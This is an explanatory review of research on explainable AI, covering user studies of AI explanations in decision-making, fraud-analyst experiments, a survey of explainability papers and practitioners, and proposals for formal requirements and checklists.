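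The 283 people in the analysis were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after, but they would have done at least as well by following the AI every time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, though the interval runs from 2 to almost 22. The text hardly helped people without experience of AI tell good suggestions from bad ones, since they switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

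In one task, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. The case was easy and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers had planned to test other hypotheses and explored the data only after this surprise. They did not compare accuracy between the types of explanation, and in the first round the highlighting came from suggestions they had fixed in advance, not from a trained model. The study is better evidence about how people read explanations than about which kind is best.

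Amarasinghe and colleagues ran their experiment with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. A model automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts review those in between. In an earlier study of the same task, Jesus and colleagues had concluded that explanations made three analysts significantly more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and changed the set-up to match their normal work:

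- About 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in practice. In the earlier study it was half.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful order to a senior colleague as well as accept or reject it.
- The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in.
- Some orders came with random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether the content made a difference.

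Two analysts can be equally accurate but lose very different amounts of revenue. Suppose each judges nine of ten orders correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, and the legitimate orders are worth $1,000 in total. One approves a fraudulent order of $400. If each dollar of approved fraud costs the retailer $1.50, the loss is $600, or 60% of the legitimate total. The other blocks a legitimate order of $40. If half of such customers find another way to pay, and we ignore future purchases, the expected loss is $20, or 2%.

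With 500 orders in each condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter added anything useful. Because they changed several things at once, it is hard to tell which change made the earlier benefit disappear. The study also involved only a handful of analysts at one retailer, so there could still be a small benefit, or a larger one elsewhere.

None of these experiments varied how correct the explanations were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) finds the same gap in earlier work on whether correct explanations help people understand a model. Some studies compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones. In one of these studies, the misleading explanations also made people worse at the task when they later worked without the AI. Other studies compared different methods, whose explanations also differ in appearance and complexity.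 Neither design shows how much a somewhat more accurate explanation would help.

Guo and colleagues extended their approach to explanations of a model's internals. The decision-maker had to judge whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, given a list of the model's most important sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner needed, but showing three raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points and showing five raised it by 4, so the decision-maker left most of that information unused. The decision-maker was a language model standing in for a person, and people might do better or worse.

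### What researchers and users report

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured how much of the field's work addresses these problems. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three major machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 56% tested whether explanations were faithful to the model. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, and 11% included a user study.

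The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% is as large as the two figures of 11%, so those could be far too high if the model often answered "yes" by mistake. The figure of 77% is much more reliable, since errors of this size would still leave new methods in the majority. The model recorded only what the papers claimed, not whether their definitions or studies were sound. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

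Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had not checked whether theirs was correct. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) and that it was popular (47.1%), while 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. Yet 76.5% said the explanations had helped them at least moderately.

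These answers may mean that people benefit from methods they can't fully verify. Someone who finds a mislabelled column with the help of a SHAP plot has gained something, whatever the plot means. Or people may overestimate the benefits, as the experiments on decisions suggest. The survey can't settle this because it asked for opinions and didn't measure results. It is also small, 70.6% of the respondents worked at universities, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

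### Requirements, checklists and imperfect tools

*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes the most thorough change. Its authors object that researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses later. They would reverse the order:

1. Find out what users and others affected need to know.
2. Translate those needs into formal requirements and a defined problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
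4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Formal recourse is one of their examples, because defining the problem allowed Karimi and colleagues to show how much causal knowledge it requires.

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally verify that a requirement captures what a doctor wanted to know, so they recommend that people from different professions agree on the requirement. They also acknowledge that artificial data can't cover every real situation and are most useful for exposing methods that fail.

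A further objection is that none of the six steps requires measuring whether anyone decides better. Haufe and colleagues are wary of relying on people's judgment alone because an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. But this concern applies less to counting how many frauds experts catch with an explanation than to asking them whether they like it.

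Moshkovitz and colleagues do include people. Their checklist is for authors and reviewers of papers.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear definition? | A precise objective | A circular or missing goal |
| Could the claims turn out to be false? | An experiment could refute them | The paper assumes them without evidence |
| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | A test that fits the objective | A convincing picture |
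| Is there an application? | A specific real use | "Helps trust" |
| Has anyone tested it in context? | A study with the intended users | Only computed scores |

They respond to several objections. One is that new methods give practitioners useful results quickly, while foundations may take years. They reply that a few well-understood principles could save more work than a long series of small improvements. Another objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, rising accuracy on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has no such measure. This is a good reply, but it supports better measures more than formal definitions.

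A paper can also do well on the first question and still produce bad advice. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their precise objective, but that objective led to a suggested grade average of 8.4 for a law student. The last question is the most likely to catch such an error, but answering it takes the most resources. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper will meet all five criteria, and they allow validated substitutes when a user study is not possible.

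Molnar's book, which advises mixing approaches freely, is the best-known argument for using imperfect methods in the meantime. When an importance score led Molnar to better snow data for his water-supply forecasts, he didn't need to know exactly what the score measured, because he could check the new forecasts against the actual water supply and would have lost only some time if the score had been misleading.

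This defence is strong when following a bad lead takes little effort and the mistake soon becomes clear. It is much weaker for a rejected loan applicant, who may spend a year acting on an explanation before learning that it was wrong. It also depends on people checking their leads, and nearly half of the respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

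The phone company can test an explanation more easily than the applicant can. If an importance score suggests that emails drive customers away, the marketing team can send fewer emails to a randomly chosen half of its at-risk customers and compare how many leave in each half.
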